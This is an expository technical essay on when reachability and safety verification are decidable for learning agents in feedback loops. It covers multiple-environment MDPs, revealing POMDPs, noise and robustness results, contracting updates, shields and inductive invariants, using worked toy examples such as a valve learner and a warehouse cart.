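*The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doven et al., 2025) explains the model with two card games. In the first, someone has removed one card from a deck of 52, and the agent has to name it. Before answering, the agent may look at a random card and put it back as often as it likes. If it keeps drawing until it has seen 51 different cards, which takes about 230 draws on average, it wins with probability one. In the second game, someone has added a second copy of one card, and the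 agent has to name that card. It can draw many times and name the card it has seen most often. With enough draws, its chance of winning gets as close to one as it likes, but never reaches one because the sample can always mislead it.

In a general POMDP, no algorithm can decide whether policies can succeed with probability arbitrarily close to one, as in the game with the added card. For multiple-environment MDPs, Chatterjee and colleagues prove that this question is PSPACE-complete, and solvable in polynomial time if the number of environments is fixed. Deciding whether some strategy succeeds with probability one in every environment is also PSPACE-complete. Their algorithm for approximating the highest success probability that an agent can guarantee in every environment works to within any given error, but needs doubly exponential space.

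Bordais and Raskin (2026), in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, reduced this to exponential space, or polynomial space if the input gives the probabilities in unary. They first consider an agent that starts with a known probability for each environment, its *prior*, and updates these probabilities after each transition. Their algorithm shortens the list of possible environments as it goes. It removes an environment when a transition occurs that is impossible there. It can also remove an environment that has become very unlikely, since this changes the best success probability by at most the probability removed. A single remaining environment is an ordinary MDP, which is easy to solve. Bordais and Raskin then show that the best guarantee over all environments equals the lowest value that any prior gives.

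They attribute the decidability to the fact that the agent's uncertainty, measured as entropy, never increases. This holds only on average. In their example, a deck contains two copies of one card and one of another, and the agent starts out 75% sure that card 2 is the duplicate. If it draws card 2, it becomes 86% sure, but if it draws card 1, it becomes only 60% sure, so its uncertainty rises. On average, a draw reduces the entropy from 0.81 to 0.75 bits. In a PFA, each letter can add uncertainty through new coin tosses, and no observations remove it. Bordais and Raskin prove that any POMDP in which the entropy never increases can be translated into a multiple-environment MDP, which may be exponentially larger.

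These results give some support to the earlier doubt about blind POMDPs. If the only hidden fact is which of finitely many environments is the true one, a designer can compute, to any desired accuracy, how well the best possible learner would do. The same holds for a data supplier who sees a learner's parameters but doesn't know which of ten candidate update rules it uses. However, the algorithms may give either answer if the true value is within the allowed error of the threshold, so they don't settle the exact threshold question. They also need a finite list of candidates, whereas an unknown probability can usually take infinitely many values.

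### Environments that sometimes reveal their state

A hidden state that keeps changing is also manageable if signals reveal it often enough. Belly and colleagues call a POMDP *strongly revealing* if every transition has a positive chance of producing a signal that identifies the new state. A program can check this in polynomial time by going through the transitions. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing POMDPs*, prove that the highest probability of reaching a goal in such a POMDP can be computed to within any given error in exponential time. They also prove that if policies can reach the goal with probability arbitrarily close to one, some policy reaches it with probability exactly one.

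The announcements have to be possible at every transition. Belly and colleagues call a POMDP *weakly revealing* if, whatever the agent does, it learns the exact state infinitely often with probability one. The automaton with the bell has this property if the agent can also recognise the goal and the dead end. If the agent never stops, the bell rings infinitely often, and if the agent stops, it knows the state from then on. Yet the threshold question for this POMDP is undecidable. The POMDP isn't strongly revealing, because nothing identifies the new state when the automaton reads a letter.

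Belly and colleagues find a similar boundary for objectives that concern the whole infinite run. They give each state a whole number, and a run succeeds if the highest number that occurs infinitely often is even. The numbers 1 and 2 are enough to require that a robot keep returning to its charger, and 0 and 1 are enough to require that it eventually stay away from a staircase for good. For POMDPs in general, no algorithm can decide whether some policy satisfies the staircase condition with probability one.

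| Type of POMDP | Numbers used | Can a policy succeed with probability one? |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly revealing | Any | EXPTIME-complete |
| Weakly revealing | 0, 1 and 2 | EXPTIME-complete |
| Weakly revealing | 1, 2 and 3 | Undecidable |

In the decidable cases, a program only has to track which states are possible, not how likely they are. With the numbers 1, 2 and 3, likelihood can matter. In one of Belly and colleagues' examples, the agent gambles repeatedly and must lose only finitely often. It can achieve this with probability one by waiting longer before each successive gamble, so that the risks shrink fast enough, but no finite-memory policy can do so.

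Belly and colleagues also compared their exact algorithm with three standard deep reinforcement learning methods on a version of the tiger problem. An agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors before opening one, and in this version listening occasionally reveals for certain where the tiger is. The trained agents did not match the exact algorithm. This is weak evidence about learning in general, since each agent had only 10,000 training steps and default settings, but it shows that a standard learner can fail to find a policy that exists and is computable.

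For a data supplier, a system is strongly revealing if every update has some chance of exposing the learner's parameters, for example through a leaked checkpoint. A verifier can also add such revealing signals to the model. Belly and colleagues propose this as an "optimistic" analysis of any POMDP. If no policy succeeds with probability one even with the added signals, none does without them. The same reasoning applies to other probability thresholds, because a supplier can ignore the signals. The highest probability of success with the signals is therefore an upper bound for a supplier who never receives them, and Asadi and colleagues' algorithm can approximate it.

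Making the glimpses rarer doesn't always bring this bound close to the true value. In the example with the one-bit parameter and the jamming valve, suppose the supplier can also send a data item that changes nothing. If each update has a one in a million chance of exposing the parameter, the supplier can keep sending this item until the parameter is exposed, and so open the valve with probability one. The bound is therefore 1 for any nonzero chance of a glimpse, but without glimpses the supplier succeeds only half the time.

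## Restrictions that make the question answerable

Proving reachability undecidable by reduction from halting requires a computable translation of machines into loops, where each loop can carry out any number of machine steps and enters a target exactly when its machine halts. A restriction restores decidability only if it rules out every such translation. Finite memory does this by limiting the number of configurations. The restrictions below can still allow infinitely many joint states, and each has a drawback.

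### Noise in a bounded space

Siegelmann and Sontag's networks keep every activation between 0 and 1, so they must distinguish states that lie arbitrarily close together. *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* (Maass and Orponen, 1998) proves that random noise makes this impossible. The proof covers systems whose state is a point in a bounded region. At each step the system reads an input symbol, moves to a new point by a fixed rule, and then shifts at random according to a probability density. The system recognises a set of words if, for some fixed ρ > 0, it accepts every word in the set with probability at least 1/2 + ρ and every other word with probability at most 1/2 − ρ.

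A finite automaton can recognise any set of words that such a noisy system recognises. This holds even if the noise is extremely weak, the weights are arbitrary real numbers and the running time is unlimited, as long as the noise density satisfies a mild continuity condition. After each shift, the system's future depends on a smooth density instead of an exact point, and only finitely many such densities can differ from one another by more than a given amount. If two inputs lead to nearly the same density, the system has to treat them alike. No encoding can therefore keep infinitely many configurations reliably apart, so the second premise fails.

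Maass and Orponen also prove a converse. Whenever a finite automaton recognises a set of words over a two-letter alphabet, some recurrent network recognises the same set without error, provided the noise stays below a fixed bound.

The theorem requires every word's acceptance probability to stay at least a fixed distance from 1/2. A probabilistic automaton also makes fresh random choices at each step, but its acceptance probabilities can come arbitrarily close to the threshold λ, and its emptiness problem, whether any word is accepted with probability above λ, is undecidable. Noise therefore doesn't make it decidable whether some data sequence corrupts a learner with probability above λ.

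Noise can also make the question easy to answer for a given loop, by ensuring that the loop eventually enters the bad set with probability 1. Suppose that from every state, the noise moves the loop into the bad set on the next turn with probability at least p > 0. The loop then avoids the bad set for n turns with probability at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows. If p is one in a million, the loop is more likely than not to have entered the bad set after about 693,000 turns. Gaussian noise confined to a bounded region has this effect for any bad set with positive volume.

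### Errors that shrink to zero

Asarin and Bouajjani (2001), in *Perturbed Turing Machines and Hybrid Systems*, consider worst-case errors instead of random ones. At each step, the system may land anywhere within distance ε of its correct next state. They ask whether the system can reach the target for *every* ε above zero.

For example, in exact arithmetic, the weight w of the valve learner with threshold c approaches 1 from below. With errors smaller than ε, w can rise above 1 but always stays below 1 + 2ε.

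- With c = 0.9, the valve opens even without errors.
- With c = 1.1, it stays closed if ε is at most 0.05.
- With c = 1, it never opens in exact arithmetic, but errors of any size can open it, because w eventually comes so close to 1 that a tiny upward error is enough.

A system is *robust* if sufficiently small errors never change whether a state is reachable. The valve system is not robust when its threshold is 1.

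Asarin and Bouajjani prove that a program can confirm every "no" answer to the question with vanishing errors. The program divides the bounded state space into finitely many cells of width δ and draws an arrow from one cell to another if some point in the first moves to within δ of the second. If no path of arrows leads to the target's cell, errors smaller than δ can't take the system there. Otherwise, the program tries a finer grid.

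Even so, it is undecidable whether a target remains reachable under arbitrarily small errors. Asarin and Bouajjani take a system that simulates a Turing machine and add a coordinate h, which starts at 2 and stays there in exact arithmetic. The system jumps to its target if h falls to 1, but it stops for good if the simulated machine halts first. Errors of size ε need about 1/ε steps to bring h down to 1. If the machine runs forever, errors of any size can eventually do this, but if it halts, small enough errors can't do it in time. The target is therefore reachable under arbitrarily small errors exactly when the machine never halts.

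| Question | Can a program confirm every "yes"? | Can a program confirm every "no"? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the exact system reach the target? | Yes | No |
| Can the system reach the target under arbitrarily small errors? | No | Yes |

For a robust system the two questions have the same answer, so a program can decide reachability by running both procedures side by side until one finishes. In *Robust computations with dynamical systems*, Bournez, Graça and Hainry extend this result to computable systems on a bounded, closed domain that are *Lipschitz*, meaning that one step multiplies the distance between two states by at most a fixed factor L. In deliberately provocative terms, they describe the undecidability of safety verification on such domains as an artefact of the modelling.

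That conclusion depends on knowing that the system is robust, and no algorithm can test this for every start and target. If one could, we could also decide reachability. When small errors don't affect the answer, the two procedures would settle it. When they do, the target must be unreachable in exact arithmetic, because errors can only add possible runs. But reachability is undecidable for Siegelmann and Sontag's networks, even though they are Lipschitz and bounded.

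Many policies also jump from one action to another at a threshold, so the closed loop isn't Lipschitz. Asarin and Bouajjani state their theorem for piecewise affine maps, which may jump. In *Measuring robustness of dynamical systems* (2023), Blanc and Bournez found a step in the theorem's proof ambiguous and gave a new proof for Lipschitz maps.

Whether reachability becomes decidable also depends on exactly how an error is defined. Asarin and Bouajjani contrast their theorem with a result on hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete switches. Thomas Henzinger and Jean-François Raskin showed that reachability remains undecidable for hybrid systems that allow small perturbations of the whole trajectory.

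### How much precision robustness requires

*Quantifiying the Robustness of Dynamical Systems* (Blanc and Bournez, 2024) shows that the size of the errors a system tolerates determines how hard reachability is. Let n be the number of bits needed to write down the start and the target. If, for some polynomial p, errors of size 2^(−p(n)) never change the answer, then reachability is in PSPACE. Conversely, every problem in PSPACE translates into reachability for a piecewise affine map that tolerates errors of this kind.

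The proof in the 2023 version uses a grid similar to Asarin and Bouajjani's. Cells smaller than ε/(2L + 2) are fine enough to represent errors of size ε. For the valve with c = 1.1, L is 1/2 and ε is 0.05, so cells smaller than about 0.0167 are enough. With d parameters and cells of width 2^(−m), there are about 2^(dm) cells, as many as there are settings of d parameters with m bits each. Assuming robustness thus reduces the question to one about a finite system again, but an exponentially large one.

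Limiting the length or duration of runs instead, again by a polynomial, makes reachability decidable in polynomial time. In these results, precision corresponds to memory and run length to computing time.

### Simulations that correct their errors

The results about noise assume a bounded state space. In an unbounded space, configurations can lie a fixed distance apart, and the system can remove errors before they build up. *Robust Simulations of Turing Machines with Analytic Maps and Flows* (Graça, Campagnolo and Buescu) gives explicit smooth maps that simulate Turing machines despite errors. *Analytic one-dimensional maps and two-dimensional ordinary differential equations* (Graça and Zhong, 2021) shows that a one-variable map is enough.

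These simulations encode configurations as whole numbers. The smooth function x − sin(2πx)/(2π) corrects errors near whole numbers because its slope is zero at each of them. It moves 3.1 to about 3.006, reducing an error of 0.1 to less than 0.007. As Bournez and colleagues explain, squeezing the unbounded space into a bounded one also shrinks the errors. A simulation that tolerates errors of a fixed size in the unbounded space then tolerates only errors that shrink to zero.

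In the corridor, which is a closed loop, reachability is still undecidable with errors below 1/2 if the loop rounds the cart's cell and the learner's weight after each turn. Both are whole numbers, so rounding removes these errors. It would not always remove Gaussian noise, which has no fixed limit and would eventually exceed 1/2.

Noise doesn't rule out long computations in a bounded space either. Abbe and Sandon's training construction tolerates small errors, but the size of error it tolerates shrinks as the number of updates grows, so it doesn't contradict Maass and Orponen's theorem. A noisy network of fixed size may still act as a finite automaton with exponentially many states. Digital hardware routinely corrects errors in stored bits, so analog noise is a weak reason to expect that an agent with growing files or a replay buffer that keeps growing is easy to verify.

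### A bounded number of updates

If the loop runs for at most n turns, the third premise fails. Reaching a target can then show only whether the machine halts within those turns, which we can check by running it for n turns.

Limiting the number of *updates* can make reachability decidable, even in exact arithmetic. Suppose a deterministic environment has |S| states and the learner stores only its parameters. Between two updates, only the environment's state changes, so within |S| turns the loop either makes another update or repeats a state. If it repeats a state, it will never update again. With at most n updates, a program can therefore decide reachability by following the loop for (n + 1)·|S| turns. For 1,000 updates and 100 environment states, that is 100,100 turns. If the environment is unbounded, a limit on updates isn't enough, because a frozen network can control a two-counter machine.

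Covering a whole region of starting parameters takes more work. Suppose the valve learner with c = 0.9 may start with any weight w from 0 to 0.5. After three updates, w is between 0.875 and 0.9375, so the valve has opened from some starts but not others. Working backwards shows that three updates are enough only if the starting weight is at least 0.2, while four are enough from every start.

For a frozen ReLU network in a loop, the corresponding sets are finite unions of *polyhedra*, which are regions bounded by flat faces. Schilling and Zimmermann note that a ReLU network maps each polyhedron to a finite union of polyhedra. If the plant also does this, a program can compute the exact set of states after any given number of turns.

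The number of pieces can grow quickly. On each example, a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss either changes its weights or leaves them alone, depending on which side of a boundary they lie. Each example can therefore split every piece in two, and thirty examples could produce more than a billion pieces. Training a ReLU network with hidden layers also multiplies weights by one another, so the pieces have curved boundaries. Alfred Tarski's decision procedure for polynomial inequalities can handle these in principle, but it requires much more computation.

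### Checking each update before using it

A designer who doesn't want to limit the number of updates can check each new set of parameters before the learner uses it. The check is whether the loop would ever enter the bad set if those parameters stayed fixed. This is decidable in a finite environment, provided the policy has no other growing memory.

Whether a policy passes a safety check can depend on the starting state. Suppose a machine can be at rest, moving or broken. Policy A alternates it between rest and moving. Policy B keeps a resting machine at rest but breaks a moving one. Both policies are safe for a machine that starts at rest. But if the learner follows A and switches to B while the machine is moving, the machine breaks.

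The check should therefore start from the state in which the new parameters would take effect, and the learner should keep its old parameters if the new ones fail. If the first parameters also pass the check, then at every step the current parameters would keep the loop out of the bad set if they were never updated again. A step under safe parameters leads to a state from which they are still safe, and an update replaces them only with parameters that pass. The loop therefore never enters the bad set, however many updates it makes and however many digits the parameters have.

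This method has to check each update, though it doesn't have to predict them. In a deterministic environment with a million states, a check may have to follow a million turns. If the loop keeps running during the check, the check has to cover every state the old policy could reach in the meantime. The learner also has to reject parameters that are safe only if a later update corrects them. The guarantee covers only the bad set used in the check, so whether the learner ever reaches some other state can remain undecidable.

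### Updates that converge

Suppose instead that every update applies the same map g to the parameters, and that g is a *contraction*, meaning that it multiplies the distance between any two parameter vectors by at most q, for some known number q below 1. Gradient descent on the full data set, with a fixed quadratic loss and weight decay, is an example if the step size is small enough.

By Banach's fixed-point theorem, the parameters then converge to a single limit θ* from every start. After t updates their distance from θ* is at most

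qᵗ · |θ₁ − θ₀| / (1 − q),

where θ₀ and θ₁ are the parameters before and after the first update. Let the target T be a region described by finitely many linear inequalities, with all numbers rational. A program can compute θ₁, θ₂, θ₃ and so on, each with this bound on its distance from the limit, until it knows that one of the following holds:

- θ* lies inside T, away from the boundary. The parameters eventually come so close to θ* that they are in T too, so the answer is "yes".
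- θ* lies outside T, at a distance of at least some r above zero. Once the bound falls below r, no later parameters can be in T. The program only has to check the finitely many earlier ones.

One of these eventually becomes clear unless θ* lies exactly on the boundary of T. Reachability is therefore decidable for a single contracting map whose limit is not on the boundary. The valve learner has q = 1/2 and limit 1. For c = 0.9 the answer is "yes", and for c = 1.1 the program only has to check the first few weights. For c = 1 the limit is on the boundary, so the program runs forever even though the valve never opens.

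The program needs a number q, or some other computable bound on the remaining distance, to determine when it can stop checking. A theorem stating only that the learner eventually converges doesn't provide such a bound.

For limits on the boundary, reachability can be as hard as halting, as the following original construction shows. Take a saturated network x′ = σ(Ax + b) that simulates a Turing machine. Add a number s that starts at 1, and store y = s·x instead of x. The new update is

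s′ = s/C and y′ = clip(Ay + bs)/C,

where "clip" cuts off each entry below 0 and above s, and C is a constant. If y = s·x before an update, Ay + bs is s·(Ax + b), and clipping it gives s·σ(Ax + b). Dividing by C then gives s′·x′, so the relation still holds afterwards.

For a large enough C, this map is a contraction with limit 0. Let the target be the set where the entry of y for the halting unit is at least s. That entry is 0 until the machine halts and then equals s. Since s never reaches 0, the system enters the target exactly when the machine halts. The limit, where s and that entry are both 0, lies on the target's boundary.

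A contraction can still carry out an unlimited computation, but on an ever smaller scale, so the second premise still holds. The third premise fails if the target's boundary is some distance from the limit, because the computation soon becomes too small to affect whether the system is in the target.

### When the environment switches between maps

The contraction argument requires the same map at every update. In a closed loop, the learner's actions can change its data, which changes the map.

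Suppose the environment gives the valve learner a reward of 1 when its action reveals that w is below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. The learner replaces w with (w + 1)/2 after a reward of 1 and with w/2 after a reward of 0. Each map halves the distance between any two weights it is applied to. But a weight of 0.499 moves to 0.7495 while a weight of 0.501 moves to 0.2505, so the distance between them grows from 0.002 to 0.499 because they are updated by different maps. Repeating the first map alone would bring w toward 1, and repeating the second would bring it toward 0, but the learner approaches neither limit. Starting from w = 0, it settles into alternating between values close to 1/3 and 2/3.

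The question stays answerable when the learner switches between updates in a fixed, repeating order. If a learner cycles through a list of examples and each update is a contraction, a full pass through the list is also a single contraction. A program can then apply the argument separately to each position in the list.

If the environment is unbounded, requiring contracting updates doesn't make reachability decidable. The environment can run a two-counter machine and give rewards of 0 until it halts and 1 from then on. The weight, starting at 0, then rises to 0.9 if and only if the machine halts. It is less clear how hard the question is for a finite environment that reacts to one weight. Bournez and Pouly describe reachability for piecewise affine maps on the real line as a famous open problem. The learner that alternates near 1/3 and 2/3 follows such a map, though reachability may be easier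 to decide when the map is contracting.

### Leaving the learner out

A verifier can avoid analysing the updates by assuming that the learner might take any permitted action at any time. It then needs to track only the environment's state instead of the joint state. If no sequence of permitted actions leads to a bad state, no learner can reach one, whatever its parameters. Verification researchers call this model an *over-approximation*, because it includes every run of the real loop and usually others.

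For example, suppose a cart in a warehouse starts at the dock and has two actions.

| State | "Forward" leads to | "Turn" leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Dock | Aisle | Dock |
| Aisle | Store | Ramp |
| Store | Dock | Aisle |
| Ramp | Pit | Pit |
| Pit | Pit | Pit |

A search from the dock finds the aisle after one step, the store and the ramp after two, and the pit after three, so it raises an alarm.

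Suppose the learner is the one from the valve example. Every action earns a reward of 1, w starts at 0, and the learner chooses "forward" while w is below 1 and "turn" once w is at least 1. In exact arithmetic w never reaches 1, so the cart keeps going from dock to aisle to store and back, and the alarm is false.

But if the computer rounds w to three decimal places, w reaches 1 after ten updates, when the cart is in the aisle. On the eleventh turn the cart moves onto the ramp, and on the twelfth it falls into the pit. The search gives the same result for both versions because it does not depend on the learner's arithmetic. If a barrier blocks the way from the aisle to the ramp, the search finds only the dock, the aisle and the store, so both versions are safe.

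The search checks each state-action pair once. With a million environment states and ten actions, that makes ten million transitions, regardless of how many parameters the learner has. If the environment has a short description but exponentially many states, the search can again take exponential time.

Reachability can be decidable even when the environment is infinite. If we leave out the learner in the corridor and allow either button on every turn, the result is a nondeterministic one-counter machine, for which reachability is decidable. But false alarms occur here too. The sample program never halts when the cart starts in cell 1 and the weight is 2, but when either button is allowed, pressing green once and then red takes the panel to its halt line.

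### Shields

A *shield* is a filter between the learner and the environment that replaces dangerous actions with safe ones. To build a shield for a finite environment, a program first marks the bad states. It then marks each state where every available action could lead to a marked state, repeating until it finds no more. The shield blocks any action that could lead from an unmarked state to a marked one.

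In the warehouse, the program first marks the pit and then the ramp, where both actions lead to the pit. The aisle stays unmarked because "forward" leads to the store. The shield therefore blocks only one action, turning in the aisle. Blocking only the actions that lead directly into the pit isn't enough, because no safe action would be left on the ramp.

The learner can keep training behind the shield, and its weights can even simulate a Turing machine, but no values of the weights can bring the cart into the pit. The third premise fails because no halting computation can lead to the target.

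The guarantee holds only if the model of the environment includes everything the learner can do and every effect its actions can have. A cautious shield can also make the system useless. Suppose that going forward in the aisle has a one in a billion chance of ending on the ramp. Both actions in the aisle can then lead to a marked state, so the program also marks the aisle, and the shield keeps the cart at the dock forever. A designer who accepts a small risk can instead calculate the lowest achievable probability of reaching the pit, which is possible for any finite MDP.

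### Invariants that include part of the learner

The dock, the aisle and the store form an *inductive invariant* for the shielded cart because they include the starting state but no bad states, and no step leads out of them. The Busy Beaver proofs relied on such sets.

An invariant can also include facts about the learner, which may remove a false alarm without the need for a shield. For the cart in exact arithmetic, one such invariant is the set of joint states in which the cart is at the dock, in the aisle or in the store, and w is below 1. In each of these states the learner chooses "forward", which moves the cart to another of the three places, and the update keeps w below 1, so the cart is safe.

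Rounding invalidates the condition that w is below 1 because that condition has no margin for error. Blanc and Bournez consider invariants that hold even if every step has an error of up to ε. If the learner turns only when w is at least 1.1, the condition that w is non-negative and below 1.1 is an invariant of this kind. An update takes such a weight to a value that is at least 0.5 and below 1.05, so an error below 0.05 can't bring it to 1.1.

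Blanc and Bournez prove that a system is robust exactly when each unreachable state is excluded by an invariant with some margin. If a Lipschitz system on a closed box maps rational numbers computably to rational numbers, a program can find these invariants by trying finer and finer grids. Each invariant is a finite union of balls, so an engineer can check it independently.

### Why one-sided methods are possible

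A program that searches for invariants, or leaves out the learner, returns either "safe" or "don't know", and is always correct when it returns "safe". Undecidability doesn't rule out such a program, because it doesn't have to settle every case.

If unreachability is not semi-decidable for a class of loops, such as the deterministic loops that simulate two-counter machines, then any program that never wrongly answers "safe" must fail to certify infinitely many safe loops in that class. If it failed on only finitely many, we could add a list of those loops to the program, and it would then confirm every case of unreachability in the class, which no program can do. An improved program may certify a loop that the old one couldn't, but the same argument applies to it.
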